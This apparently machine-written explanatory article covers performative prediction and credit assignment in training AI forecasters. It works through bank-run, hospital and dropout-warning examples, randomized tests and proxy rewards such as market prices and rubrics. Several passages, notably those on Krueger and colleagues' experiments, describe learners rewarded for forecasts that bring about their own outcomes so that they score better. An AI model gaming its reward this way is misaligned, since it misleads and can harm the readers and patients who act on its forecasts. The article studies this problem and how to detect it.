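Defecting always raises the current round's reward by ½ and lowers the next round's by 1. A program that counts only the current reward should defect, which is what Krueger and colleagues wanted. Cooperating would mean the program had learned to give up reward now to improve its later circumstances.

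With ordinary training, the programs almost never cooperated, and they passed the number test too. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. But with large populations and short intervals, the programs often cooperated, and in the number test they often made the bad prediction that makes the next round easier.

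One reason the learners cooperated is that when selection happens only after several rounds, an action's later benefits can affect it. But they also cooperated when selection happened after every round and used only that round's reward.

Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One starts to defect and earns ½, so the software copies it over a second learner. In the next round, the second learner also defects and earns ½ because its slot had a history of cooperation, while the first earns −½. The software then copies the second over the first. By the same rules, both earn −½ in the following round while the three cooperators still earn 0, so copying starts to bring cooperation back. Each learner's score depends partly on what the previous learner in its slot did, and the two usually behave alike.

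A newspaper could create the same selection without meaning to. Suppose it runs ten regional editions, each with its own version of the forecaster, trained only by re-asking. Twice a year, it copies the two versions with the best Brier scores over the two with the worst. Under the bank-run formula, a version in a region that has settled at 90% scores 0.09, and one in a region still near 60% scores 0.24. The newspaper copies the first over the second and publishes forecasts of 90% in the second region, which spreads the panic there.

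### Correlation without a population

Krueger and colleagues also tested correlation by itself, using Q-learning without a population. They set the program to count only the immediate reward from each action, and it kept an average of those rewards for each action. It usually took the action with the higher average, but it acted at random 10% of the time.

If the previous move had nothing to do with the current one, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the program would defect. But the program usually repeats its previous move, so most defections follow another defection and earn −½, while most cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. Occasional random defections during a cooperative stretch earn ½ and raise the average for defecting until the program switches. It then earns −½ several times in a row, and the average falls until the program switches back.

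In three of the five runs in the paper's main results, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Across 30 runs, including those five, it mostly cooperated in 10. The pattern persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000.

However, this happened only when the researchers gave the program one invented memory, of earning −½ for defecting after a defection, and set its first round as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The learners were also very simple, with only two actions. The runs show that correlation can pass credit to a learner designed not to receive it, but they give little evidence of how often this would happen in a large language model.

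### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. They run several copies of the environment and move the learners between them, so a learner that cooperates makes the next round easier for the learner that replaces it. With swapping, the Q-learning programs never settled on mostly cooperating, and with population-based training the unwanted behaviour fell almost to the level of ordinary training. The exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

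Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, where a recommender predicted which type of article each user would click on. Showing an article made that type of user more interested in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. The extra change appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce it, and without population-based training, swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this environment, because the copies of the environment diverge and the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

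The newspaper could rotate its versions among regions in the same way, so that no version would benefit from how its own earlier forecasts had changed readers. But regions also become less alike over time, and rotation can't remove the credit a forecast gets for affecting its own outcome.

### Retraining while people are still reacting

Readers may still be reacting to A's forecasts when the newspaper starts publishing C's. The outcomes of C's forecasts then partly reflect the influence of A's, and the engineers have to decide whether to wait for those reactions to fade before they retrain.

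In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) compare retraining a model every round with delayed retraining, which keeps the same model in use until people have stopped reacting to it. In their framework, people's behaviour depends on the current model and on how they behaved before. They prove that if people's reactions aren't too strong, both schedules converge to a point where the model fits the behaviour it produces, so waiting isn't necessary. Retraining every round has the better guarantee, because the number of rounds needed to get within a distance δ of that point grows with log(1/δ), while for delayed retraining it grows with the square of log(1/δ).

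For example, suppose the newspaper forecasts how much money depositors will withdraw from a bank each month. Each month's withdrawals equal 1 million euros, plus 0.4 times the previous month's withdrawals, plus 0.4 times the forecast. Each retraining sets the forecast to the latest month's withdrawals. The stable point is 5 million, where the forecast matches what depositors do. If withdrawals start at 1 million and the newspaper retrains every month, they come within 0.4 million of the stable point after 11 months and 10 retrainings. If it retrains every three months to let depositors settle, getting that close takes 19 months but only 6 retrainings.

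If both factors were 0.6 instead of 0.4, retraining would never settle, because each change in the forecast would be 1.2 times as large as the one before. Withdrawals would keep rising. Waiting longer between retrainings wouldn't help, because the formula would have no stable point. With any fixed forecast, withdrawals would still level off, so the continued growth comes from the retraining. This is a version of an example by Brown and colleagues.

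They also simulated loan applicants who change their financial details to get a better credit score, using data on 18,357 people. Of the three groups of applicants, the slower ones reacted to older versions of the model, much as some readers might still be acting on A's forecast when C's comes out. The model always settled sooner when it was retrained every round, but delayed retraining needed fewer retrainings when the applicants' reactions were weak or moderate.

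A company can also choose how much data to collect before it releases an update. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) uses "greedy deployment" for releasing the model after every data point and "lazy deployment" for making many updates privately before each release. In its experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when the model had a small effect on people, and lazy deployment did better when the effect was larger.

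Most of this evidence comes from proofs and simulations. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) found few real-world experiments, partly because people can take years to react to a new model. They note that retraining with real data may then take impractically long, and that they know of no solution.

The guarantees are also about reaching a stable point, which may not be a good one, like the 90% in the bank-run formula.

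### When staff act on a risk score

Hospitals and other services often act on forecasts to prevent the predicted outcomes, which causes a different problem for the next version of the model. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% chance of returning to hospital within a month, and follow-up care cuts this to 20%. Staff arrange the care whenever the model's forecast is above 30%.

Version A forecasts that 40% of patients will return, so they get care and 20% return. Version C is trained on those outcomes and forecasts 20%, so nobody arranges care and 40% return. Version E is trained on those outcomes and forecasts 40% again. Each version's forecast matches its training data but is 20 points away from what happens after its release. C's inherited influence does harm here, because its forecast is low as a result of the earlier care and leads people to stop arranging that care.

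Simply updating a model on outcomes that its forecasts affected can make it perform worse. This is how *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes the result of *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley and colleagues, 2020). Krueger and colleagues mention a similar case in which a model rated asthma patients as being at low risk from pneumonia. Their risk was low because they were already getting more aggressive care, so a hospital that relied on the model to treat them less aggressively could have harmed them.

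Retraining can also reinforce a model's mistakes. Gower-Winter and Krempl report work by Adam and colleagues showing that when people rely too heavily on a model and it later trains on cases it made predictions about, its false alarm rate rises. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die even with curative treatment. The model flags 120 patients as likely to die, including 30 who would survive with treatment. If doctors trust the model and move 15 of those 30 to palliative care, which eases symptoms without trying to cure, and those 15 die, the records show 115 deaths. The next version trains on records in which those 15 predictions look correct, so it becomes more likely to flag similar patients.

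## How can a forecast's influence be told apart from everything else that happened before the outcome?

If a newspaper forecasts a 90% chance that a bank will fail and the bank then fails, the forecast may have helped cause the failure, or it may have been right without affecting the outcome. One bank's failure isn't enough to tell which. Even with records on thousands of banks, three things can make a forecast look more or less influential than it was.

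The same news can affect both a forecast and its outcome. Suppose 80% of banks with a bad audit report fail, compared with 10% of other banks, and a model that reads the reports forecasts those same rates. The forecast and the failure rate are then both 70 points higher for banks with bad reports. That looks like an influence strength of 1, even if nobody reads the forecasts.

Unrelated later events can decide the outcome, as when a buyer rescues a bank. Such events make some forecasts look better and others look worse, so their effects average out over many banks.

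People may also have acted on a different forecast of the same event, such as one from a rival newspaper or one the same model made in another week. The effects of these other forecasts don't average out, because forecasts about the same bank tend to agree.

Shared news is a problem when the engineers want to know how much of the score came from the forecast's influence, but not when they only care about accuracy, since a model should get credit for reading an audit report.

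### Fifty-two forecasts and one outcome

Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast about each bank every week for a year. Without forecasts, each bank would have a 70% chance of failing. Each weekly forecast has an influence strength of 0.005, so the 52 together have a strength of 0.26. Every week, the model arbitrarily forecasts 80% for one half of the banks and 60% for the other, with the same banks in each half throughout.

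The banks in the 80% group then fail 72.6% of the time and the others 67.4%, a gap of 5.2 points. One week's forecast accounts for 0.1 of those points, but if the engineers compare the two groups by their forecasts in any one week, they find the whole gap. If they add up the gaps for all 52 weeks, the forecasts seem to have moved the failure rate by 270 points.

Training makes the same mistake. An 80% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.2200 when the bank's chance of failing is 70%, and 0.2044 when it is 72.6%. Influence therefore improves each 80% forecast's score by 0.0156, but most of that comes from the influence of the other 51 forecasts. If readers had seen only one forecast, its score would have improved by only 0.0003.

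If the forecasts varied randomly from week to week, the effects of the other weeks would average out, and each forecast would get its own 0.0003 on average. But this would be very hard to detect, because the engineers would need about 420,000 banks with each forecast before a difference of 0.1 points was as large as the typical random error.

Training language models on long tasks raises a similar problem. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that standard GRPO, the method FutureWorld uses, gives the final reward to every step of an attempt, including steps that contributed nothing.

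### Attribution rules in advertising

Advertisers often have to decide how to credit several ads for one purchase. Last-touch attribution gives all the credit to the last ad before the purchase. Multi-touch rules divide the credit among the ads, either equally or with larger shares for later ones. The table applies these rules to the newspaper's 52 forecasts.

| Rule | Week 1's share of the credit | Week 52's share |
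| --- | --- | --- |
| Last touch | 0% | 100% |
| Equal split | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Time decay (a forecast four weeks older gets half as much) | 0.002% | 15.9% |
| Scoring every forecast separately | 100% | 100% |

The first three rules avoid counting the same result 52 times, but they assign credit by when each forecast was made, not by its effect. If the forecast in week 1 started the panic that ruined the bank, last touch gives all the credit to a forecast that came too late to matter. The shares also add up to 100% even if the bank would have failed without any of the forecasts. Advertisers have the same problem when a shopper types a shop's name into a search engine and clicks the ad at the top. The shopper was probably going to buy already, but last touch credits the ad.

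A causal rule has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) does this with the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. The method adds the actions one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose two newspapers publish alarming forecasts and either one alone would have started a bank run. A rule that removes one forecast at a time gives both zero credit, because the other would still have started the run. The Shapley value gives each forecast half the credit, because each comes first in half of the orders. If the run would have happened without either forecast, both get zero.

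They tested the idea in three small simulated environments. In one, a program's first choice leads either to a branch where its last choice decides the reward or to a branch where a coin flip does. The last choice on the coin-flip branch deserves no credit, and the first choice deserves more credit when it leads to the other branch. None of the earlier methods they examined assigned credit correctly in both cases. But their method estimates credit by replaying the task with some choices changed, which the newspaper can't do with a year of real events.

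### When records can show influence

Without a replay, the engineers have only their records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows when such records are enough to tell how outcomes would respond to a different forecast.

Records aren't enough to identify a forecast's influence if the forecaster is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same forecast for the same information, and if that information includes everything else that affects the outcome. Suppose the newspaper forecasts how much money depositors will withdraw from each bank. The forecast is always 2 euros for every euro of bad loans, and withdrawals always match it. Depositors might be reacting only to the bad loans, simply following the forecast, or withdrawing 1 euro per euro of bad loans plus half of whatever the newspaper forecasts. All three explanations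 fit every record. To choose between them, the engineers would need two banks with the same bad loans and different forecasts, and this forecaster will never produce such a pair, however many records they collect.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identified three situations in which the records can show influence, as long as they include the published forecasts.

- The forecasts are partly random. A company might add noise to its forecasts to protect people's privacy, for example, so similar cases get different forecasts. This shows the effect only of forecasts that such cases sometimes get. If a healthy bank never gets a forecast of 95%, the records can't show what such a forecast would do to it.
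- The forecast depends on the inputs in a more complicated way than the outcome does directly. If bad loans affect withdrawals in a straight line, the forecast has a bend in it and withdrawals bend at the same place, then depositors must be following the forecast. The engineers have to know that the direct effect is a straight line.
- The forecasts come in categories, such as low and high risk. A bank's condition changes gradually but its label changes suddenly, so a jump in withdrawals at the cutoff must come from the label. This reveals the effect on banks near the cutoff. Applying it to other banks requires assuming that the label affects them equally.

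In one experiment, researchers added simulated influence from forecasts to census data. They trained a second model to predict each person's outcome from the person's details and the forecast together, then tested it on people who had received forecasts from a different forecaster. When the original forecasts were deterministic and followed a simple formula, the second model attributed everything to the forecast and did worse than a model that ignored forecasts. With even a little random noise, a more complicated forecaster, or forecasts rounded into categories, it did about as well as a model trained on the new forecaster's own data.

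However, the simulated influence took the form the theory assumes, with each forecast affecting only the person it was about. In a bank panic, a forecast about one bank could also frighten depositors at another, and comparing the two banks would then understate the forecast's influence.

### Randomizing or withholding forecasts

The surest way to create a comparison is to assign forecasts at random, as Rosenthal and Jacobson did with their schoolchildren. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, July 2026) turns this into a general test for yes/no questions. Each case is assigned a prediction of "yes" or "no" by coin flip. The researchers then compare how often the event happens in each group, using a standard statistical test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm.

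They also derived how many cases each group needs:

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²).

s is the sum of the event's rates in the two groups, and d is the difference between those rates. The 3.84 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms. At this size the average result just reaches the threshold, so the test detects a real effect about half the time.

| Event rate after "no" | Event rate after "yes" | Cases needed in each group |
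| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70% | 46 |
| 50% | 60% | 190 |
| 50% | 52% | 4,800 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 77,000 |

Simulations, including some on six public datasets with artificial influence, matched this pattern. Whatever the number of cases, the test couldn't reliably detect some weak effects.

Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no real dataset for studying influence on outcomes, so they used records from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 1.4% of the time) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and only about 0.05% of recommendations led to a click. In repeated random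 samples of the men's data, the test found the effect 9% of the time with 10,000 records and 52% of the time with 100,000. In the women's data, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time at every sample size. This is a useful check of the test, though it used an item's position on a page rather than an actual forecast.

The test compares average outcomes, so it can miss influence that pushes cases in opposite directions. Suppose the newspaper flips a coin to decide whether to publish each forecast. Half of its forecasts are 10 points too high, half are 10 points too low, and the influence strength is 0.2. Publishing raises the failure rate by 2 points in one half of the banks and lowers it by 2 points in the other, so the overall failure rate is the same for published and withheld forecasts. To detect the influence, the engineers would have to compare banks with similar forecasts. If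 banks with a 90% forecast fail 80% of the time when the newspaper withholds it and 82% when it publishes, the formula gives a sample size of about 3,000 banks in each group.

Because a language model's answers vary, the engineers could ask it about a bank ten times and publish one of the answers at random. If the ten answers average 70% and the published one is 80%, the extra 10 points carry no information about the bank. So if banks whose published answer is above their own average fail more often than banks whose answer is below it, the forecasts must have caused the difference. With an influence strength of 0.2 and published answers that typically differ from their average by 10 points, about 2,000 banks would give an even chance of detecting the influence. Comparing banks that got 90% with banks that got 70% wouldn't work, because the model gives 90% more often to weak banks.

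Gower-Winter and Krempl's method doesn't handle late outcomes. They note that a tester would have to wait for every outcome or test only those that have arrived. Random assignment keeps the groups comparable over time, so the engineers could compare failures after three months. But a difference at that point might mean only that the forecasts had made failures happen sooner, and it could disappear by the end of the year.

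### Wisconsin's dropout forecasts

The influence of forecasts from Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System took years to measure. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 pupils who received forecasts in eighth grade, almost five years before they were due to graduate. Each forecast of on-time graduation used more than 40 pieces of information, such as test scores, family income and school size.

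Each year, the state trained a new model for each grade on the five latest year groups whose graduation results were known. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 therefore used data on pupils who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. Forecasts are on record from 2013–14, so any effect they had on those pupils was already in the training data.

Schools mainly looked at a label. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) describes lists with a green, yellow or red mark next to each pupil's name, for low, moderate or high risk. The system took a range of about 3 points either side of its forecast for each pupil and compared it with a cutoff of 78.5%. Pupils were high-risk if the whole range fell below the cutoff, low-risk if it was all above, and moderate-risk otherwise. About 11% of pupils got the high-risk label and 6%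 the moderate one, and the state advised schools to help the high-risk pupils first.

Comparing graduation rates across risk labels doesn't show whether the warnings worked, because the same disadvantages that lowered a pupil's forecast also made graduation less likely. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. If the warnings worked, a high-risk label would make a pupil more likely to graduate, but this comparison makes the label appear to lower the chance by at least 13 percentage points.

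Perdomo and colleagues dealt with this by using a regression discontinuity design, which relies on the sudden change of label at the cutoff. A pupil whose upper figure is 78.4% is nearly the same as one at 78.6%, but only the first gets the high-risk label. The researchers took pupils within one point of the cutoff and fitted

graduation rate = a + τL + βdL + γd.

Here d is the pupil's distance from the cutoff, and L is 1 for pupils below it and 0 for the rest. The formula fits a separate straight line on each side, and τ, the jump between the lines at the cutoff, estimates the effect of the label. They repeated this for the change from low to moderate risk.

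| Change of label | Pupils near the cutoff | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. However, both intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with either a useful warning system or one that did nothing. The researchers had already left out districts that never logged in to see the forecasts. They also tested whether the forecasts helped to predict graduation once a model had all the other information, and couldn't rule out zero effect there either.

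If the true effect is 4.8 points, the researchers would need about 3,800 pupils near the cutoff, twice as many as they had, for the interval to just exclude zero. Their four year groups supplied about 470 pupils each, so they would need roughly four more groups. Each group's outcomes take almost five years to resolve, so the long delay slows the measurement of influence as well as training.

The estimate covers only pupils near the cutoff and could overstate the total benefit. If a counsellor spends an hour with a pupil just below the cutoff instead of one just above it, the gap between them grows even though the school gives no more help overall.

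The forecasts were also too pessimistic throughout. Among White pupils with an 80% graduation rate, the average forecast was about 35%, and among non-White pupils with the same rate it was about 60%. Successful warnings would raise graduation rates above the forecasts, but an effect of about 5 points is far too small to explain gaps of 20 to 45 points, so most of the pessimism must have come from the model itself.

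The researchers also trained a model that used only information about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils it rated most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% for a model that also used information about each pupil. They concluded that directing help to struggling schools would have worked about as well as using the individual forecasts. The result also shows how much of the forecasts' accuracy came from circumstances the forecasts did not help create.

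### Skill and luck in hindsight

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes credit as a measure of an action's influence on an outcome. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't measure that influence directly. It credits an action with whatever comes afterwards and relies on averaging to remove the effects of everything else.

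*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays soccer with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. Standard training would make everything Alice did more likely, because her team won when she could have expected only a 50% chance beforehand. But after the match, Alice knows how good Megan is. A team with Megan wins nearly every time, so the win is almost no evidence of how well Alice played.

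Their method builds this later knowledge into the comparison. For a single forecast, the update becomes

Δw = α (R − V(x, Φ)) ∇ log π(p).

V(x, Φ), the average reward for questions like x when the later event Φ has happened, replaces the overall average R̄.

Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of failing if the central bank raises interest rates and a 50% chance if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. The model answers 60% or 80% equally often. The overall chance of failure is 70%, so both answers have an expected Brier score of 0.22 and neither deserves more credit. If rates rise and the bank fails, ordinary training, which compares each score with the overall average, gives the 80% answer a credit of +0.18 and the 60% answer +0.06. Comparing each score with the average after a rate rise instead reduces these credits to +0.10 and −0.02. Mesnard and colleagues prove that using V(x, Φ)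 for the comparison leaves the average update unchanged and never makes it noisier than the ordinary method does.

The proof requires that the action didn't affect Φ. The newspaper's forecast about one small bank won't change interest rates, but it may well cause a run on that bank, and adjusting for the run gives a very different result.

Suppose the newspaper randomly publishes a 60% or 90% forecast of a bank's failure. A run follows 20% of the 60% forecasts and 60% of the 90% forecasts. Whichever forecast was published, banks fail 90% of the time after a run and 40% of the time without one. The overall failure rate is 50% after a 60% forecast and 70% after a 90% forecast, so the higher forecast adds 20 percentage points. But if the engineers adjust for the run, the forecast seems to have had no effect, because banks with the same run status fail at the same rate under both forecasts.

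The same thing happens to the credit in training.

| What the engineers compare each reward with | Advantage of 90% over 60% |
| --- | --- |
| The average for all banks | +0.010 |
| The average for banks that also had a run, or also had none | −0.085 |
| The same average, corrected for the forecast's effect on runs | +0.010 |

In the first row, the 90% forecast scores higher because it makes failures more predictable. The second row removes almost all of that advantage. If forecasts had no effect on runs and 40% of banks had a run anyway, the 90% forecast would score 0.09 lower. The third row uses a correction from Mesnard and colleagues, which multiplies each average by the answer's usual probability divided by its probability among banks with the same run status. This restores the full credit for influence.

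Reinforcement-learning researchers normally want that credit, so for them the second row is an error, though someone who wanted to reward only foresight might prefer it. Adjusting for the run works here only because the run is the forecast's only route to the outcome and nothing hidden causes both runs and failures. If some banks have a hidden weakness that makes both runs and failures more likely, the adjustment distorts the comparison in a new way.

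*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) proposes working backwards from an outcome to estimate how relevant an earlier choice was to it. In the example of runs, the newspaper publishes the 90% forecast half the time, but 58% of the failed banks had received it. The ratio of those two shares is about 1.17, and the ratio for the 60% forecast is 0.83. A ratio of 1 would mean that the outcome gives no evidence of which forecast was published. The ratio is always 1 for a deterministic forecaster, however strong its influence, because it would have given the same forecast whatever happened later.

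Tan and colleagues estimate a similar ratio for language models. They show the model the successful final result, then measure the probability it assigns to its earlier steps. Steps with a higher probability get more credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on a simulated shopping task and from 77.6% to 91.4% on a set of simulated household tasks. But it would be a poor way to measure a forecast's influence, because a model told that a bank failed will assign a higher probability to an earlier 90% forecast of failure whether the forecast caused the failure or only predicted it.

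### Measuring influence and rewarding it

An ordinary training update makes none of these corrections. It uses the stored forecast, its score and an average score. It includes no information about later events, other forecasts or what would have happened if the forecast had not been published.

Measuring influence doesn't change this by itself. The engineers could run a randomized test, find an influence strength of 0.2 and carry on training as before, and the model would get the same credit for influence. They would have to use the measurement in the reward. In the simple model where publishing a forecast p moves the true probability from b to b + k(p − b), influence changes the expected Brier score by

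k(p − b)(1 − 2p).

Subtracting this amount removes the gain from influence. With b = 70% and k = 0.2, a forecast of 76.7% gets the best uncorrected score, 0.2073, but its corrected score is 0.2144, which is worse than the 0.21 for an honest forecast of 70%. However, the correction requires knowing b, the probability the model is supposed to learn.

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe an employment office that keeps its best training courses from people it rates as high-risk. Those people then stay unemployed, so the forecasts look accurate because the office withheld the training. Zezulka and Genin suggest that forecasters instead predict what would happen under each decision the office could make. The newspaper could do the same by forecasting a bank's chance of failure with a rescue and without one. Only one of those forecasts could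 be checked against what happened to the bank, so the engineers would still need comparable banks, some rescued and some not, to score the other.

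## What happens when an earlier signal replaces the late outcome?

Engineers who don't want to wait for an outcome can train on an earlier signal instead, such as a market price. The newspaper could score its March forecast this way within a day, rather than in December.

People who train AI forecasters have several reasons not to wait for outcomes. Questions often take weeks or months to resolve, and nobody knows in advance how long (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*). By the time they resolve, the training data are old. Resolved questions are also scarce. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US presidential elections, which happen every four years and differ each time. Past elections don't help much, because a language model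 may remember who won. Questions that resolved after the model's training data end avoid this problem, but they may all come from one period, such as an economic boom.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good the reasoning was. Chai and colleagues checked 150 attempts by leading AI agents at 30 open questions from Polymarket. The agents picked the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. With only 30 outcomes, though, a modest difference would be hard to see.

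### Market prices

On Polymarket, people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small language models to match these prices on the 512 most-traded yes/no questions, giving the models a short news summary for each. Because the price is available immediately, training doesn't have to wait for the event to resolve.

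The training minimized the cross-entropy between the forecast p and the price m:

−m ln p − (1 − m) ln(1 − p).

This is the average log loss the forecast would get if the event happened with probability m. Training cut the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 1.66 to 0.42 on questions it hadn't seen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.62. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters ended at about 0.31 and 0.41, so size made little difference. Levy thinks the short summaries limited them all, and with longer summaries Claude improved much more than the small models did.

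These numbers measure how closely a model matches Polymarket, which isn't quite the same as forecasting well. Mistakes in a model's summaries also carry over into its forecasts. In one case, the summary wrongly implied that an event had already happened, and the model forecast 100% when the market price was 0.6%.

Levy chose prices as the earlier signal after an experiment with school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for coming close to the correct answer. Another treated a correct answer of 60 as a 60% chance of 100, randomly drew 0 or 100 with those odds, and scored the model against the result. After 512 problems, the first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for writing its answer in the right format, was right about 67.5% of the time.

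Levy also tried training on real outcomes, but the models ended up forecasting 50% for everything. This result probably exaggerates the advantage of training on prices. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets dividing the rewards by their spread, the step in standard GRPO that makes forecasts overconfident, and believes it weakened the outcome-based results. Turtel and colleagues improved a model's forecasts by training on outcomes, using far more questions than Levy.

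Lee and colleagues argue that whether outcomes or market prices are the better target depends on how many similar questions the engineers have. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A single outcome, which is either 0% or 100%, typically misses that by 46 points. If the market price is 5 points off, it is a much better target. But the average of many outcomes gets closer to 70%, while the market may make the same 5-point mistake on every similar question. In that case, outcomes become the better target after about 84 questions.

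A model trained only on prices will also struggle to beat the market, so Lee and colleagues recommend using prices and outcomes together. They describe a rule from a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues that counts a forecast as correct if it lies within 15 points of the price, on the side of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast between 60% and 75% counts. This rule reduces the noise, but the engineers still have to wait for the outcome.

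Another option is a price from some weeks after the forecast, which reflects more news than the price on the day and is usually available well before the outcome. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it was sometimes the best of the three targets.

### The model's own later forecasts

Most questions have no market. Lee and colleagues suggest using the model's own later forecast as the target, as in temporal-difference learning. This is only a proposal, but it would work even for questions that never resolve cleanly, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching.

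Milkyway, the system in Wei, Gao and colleagues' *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), returns to the same unresolved question several times. On each visit it writes a note with its forecast, reasons, sources and remaining uncertainties. It then compares the notes to find what it missed earlier. If the comparison yields a lesson, such as a source to check, an editing step adds it to a short list of guidance for the next visit. The list can't contain forecasts or facts about the event. When the question resolves, Milkyway uses the outcome to decide which guidance to keep.

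With Milkyway, the first correction comes at the second visit instead of at resolution. Milkyway performed well on two benchmarks of live questions, and tests suggested that the gains came from the guidance and not just from forecasting repeatedly. But it changes only the text given to the model, not the model's parameters, so a forecast gets no credit of the kind that training assigns.

### Scores for the reasoning

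A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. A second language model can apply it as soon as the forecaster finishes, which again removes the whole delay.

UniPat AI used rubrics to train the model behind its forecasting system, Echo. According to Machine Heart's *Echo*, an article on the company's claims, each answer gets a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion, including how well it considers early signs of an event and possible triggers. Language models write candidate rubrics, which UniPat refines separately for each subject area until the rubric scores rank models in nearly the same order as their forecasting records do. Past outcomes therefore help to choose the criteria, but they aren't used to score individual answers.

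In March 2026, Echo's model led UniPat's own leaderboard with a rating of 1034.2, against 1032.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed, because the system also had new training questions and a new way of dividing up research. Han and colleagues object that rubric rewards leave a gap between what training encourages and what forecasters want.

Chai and colleagues provide better evidence. Their agent researches a question in segments and writes a summary of its beliefs at the end of each one. A judge scores the searches, the evidence, the inferences, the probability and the accuracy of the summary in each segment, using only information available at that point. Each area has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points. A segment with 22 of the 30 possible points gets a reward of 0.73. A segment with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, gets −1 regardless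 of its other scores.

They first taught a 35-billion-parameter model to use the summaries and then trained it on rubric scores with either PPO or GRPO.

| Model | Brier score on ForecastBench (229 questions) | Brier score on Polymarket (126 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any training | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After learning to use summaries | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
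| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Market prices | not reported | 0.134 |

The PPO version had the best Brier scores of any model tested, including some with over a trillion parameters, though it didn't beat the market. The rubric worked less well when the agent had no summaries and got one score for its whole attempt. In that setup, PPO training barely changed the agent's ForecastBench score (0.197) and made its Polymarket forecasts worse. The Polymarket questions all came from one week, so the results give little evidence about forecasts for a year ahead.

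### Agreement with other forecasters

Some questions resolve too late for anyone to reward the accurate forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict the forecasts of others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes a version with several teams, each trying to predict the others' forecasts. If every team expects the rest to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on. Scores are available once all the forecasts are in. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends the method for forecasts of extreme risks, where feedback on accuracy is very slow.

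Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to different scoring methods on questions that did resolve. People scored reciprocally were about as accurate as those scored with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that the reciprocal group was slightly, but not significantly, less accurate than the proper-scoring group, and that it spent as much time and consulted as many sources. However, the experiment's design was closer to scoring people against a stand-in answer than to full reciprocal scoring. A second study applied the method to questions without observable outcomes, so it couldn't test accuracy.

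These forecasters were people. If engineers scored copies of one language model on how well they agreed, the copies would probably agree because they share the same training and mistakes, not because they were accurate. Published forecasts can also influence the outcome. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once published, so the teams couldn't choose between them by aiming for accuracy.

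### Early measures of a late effect

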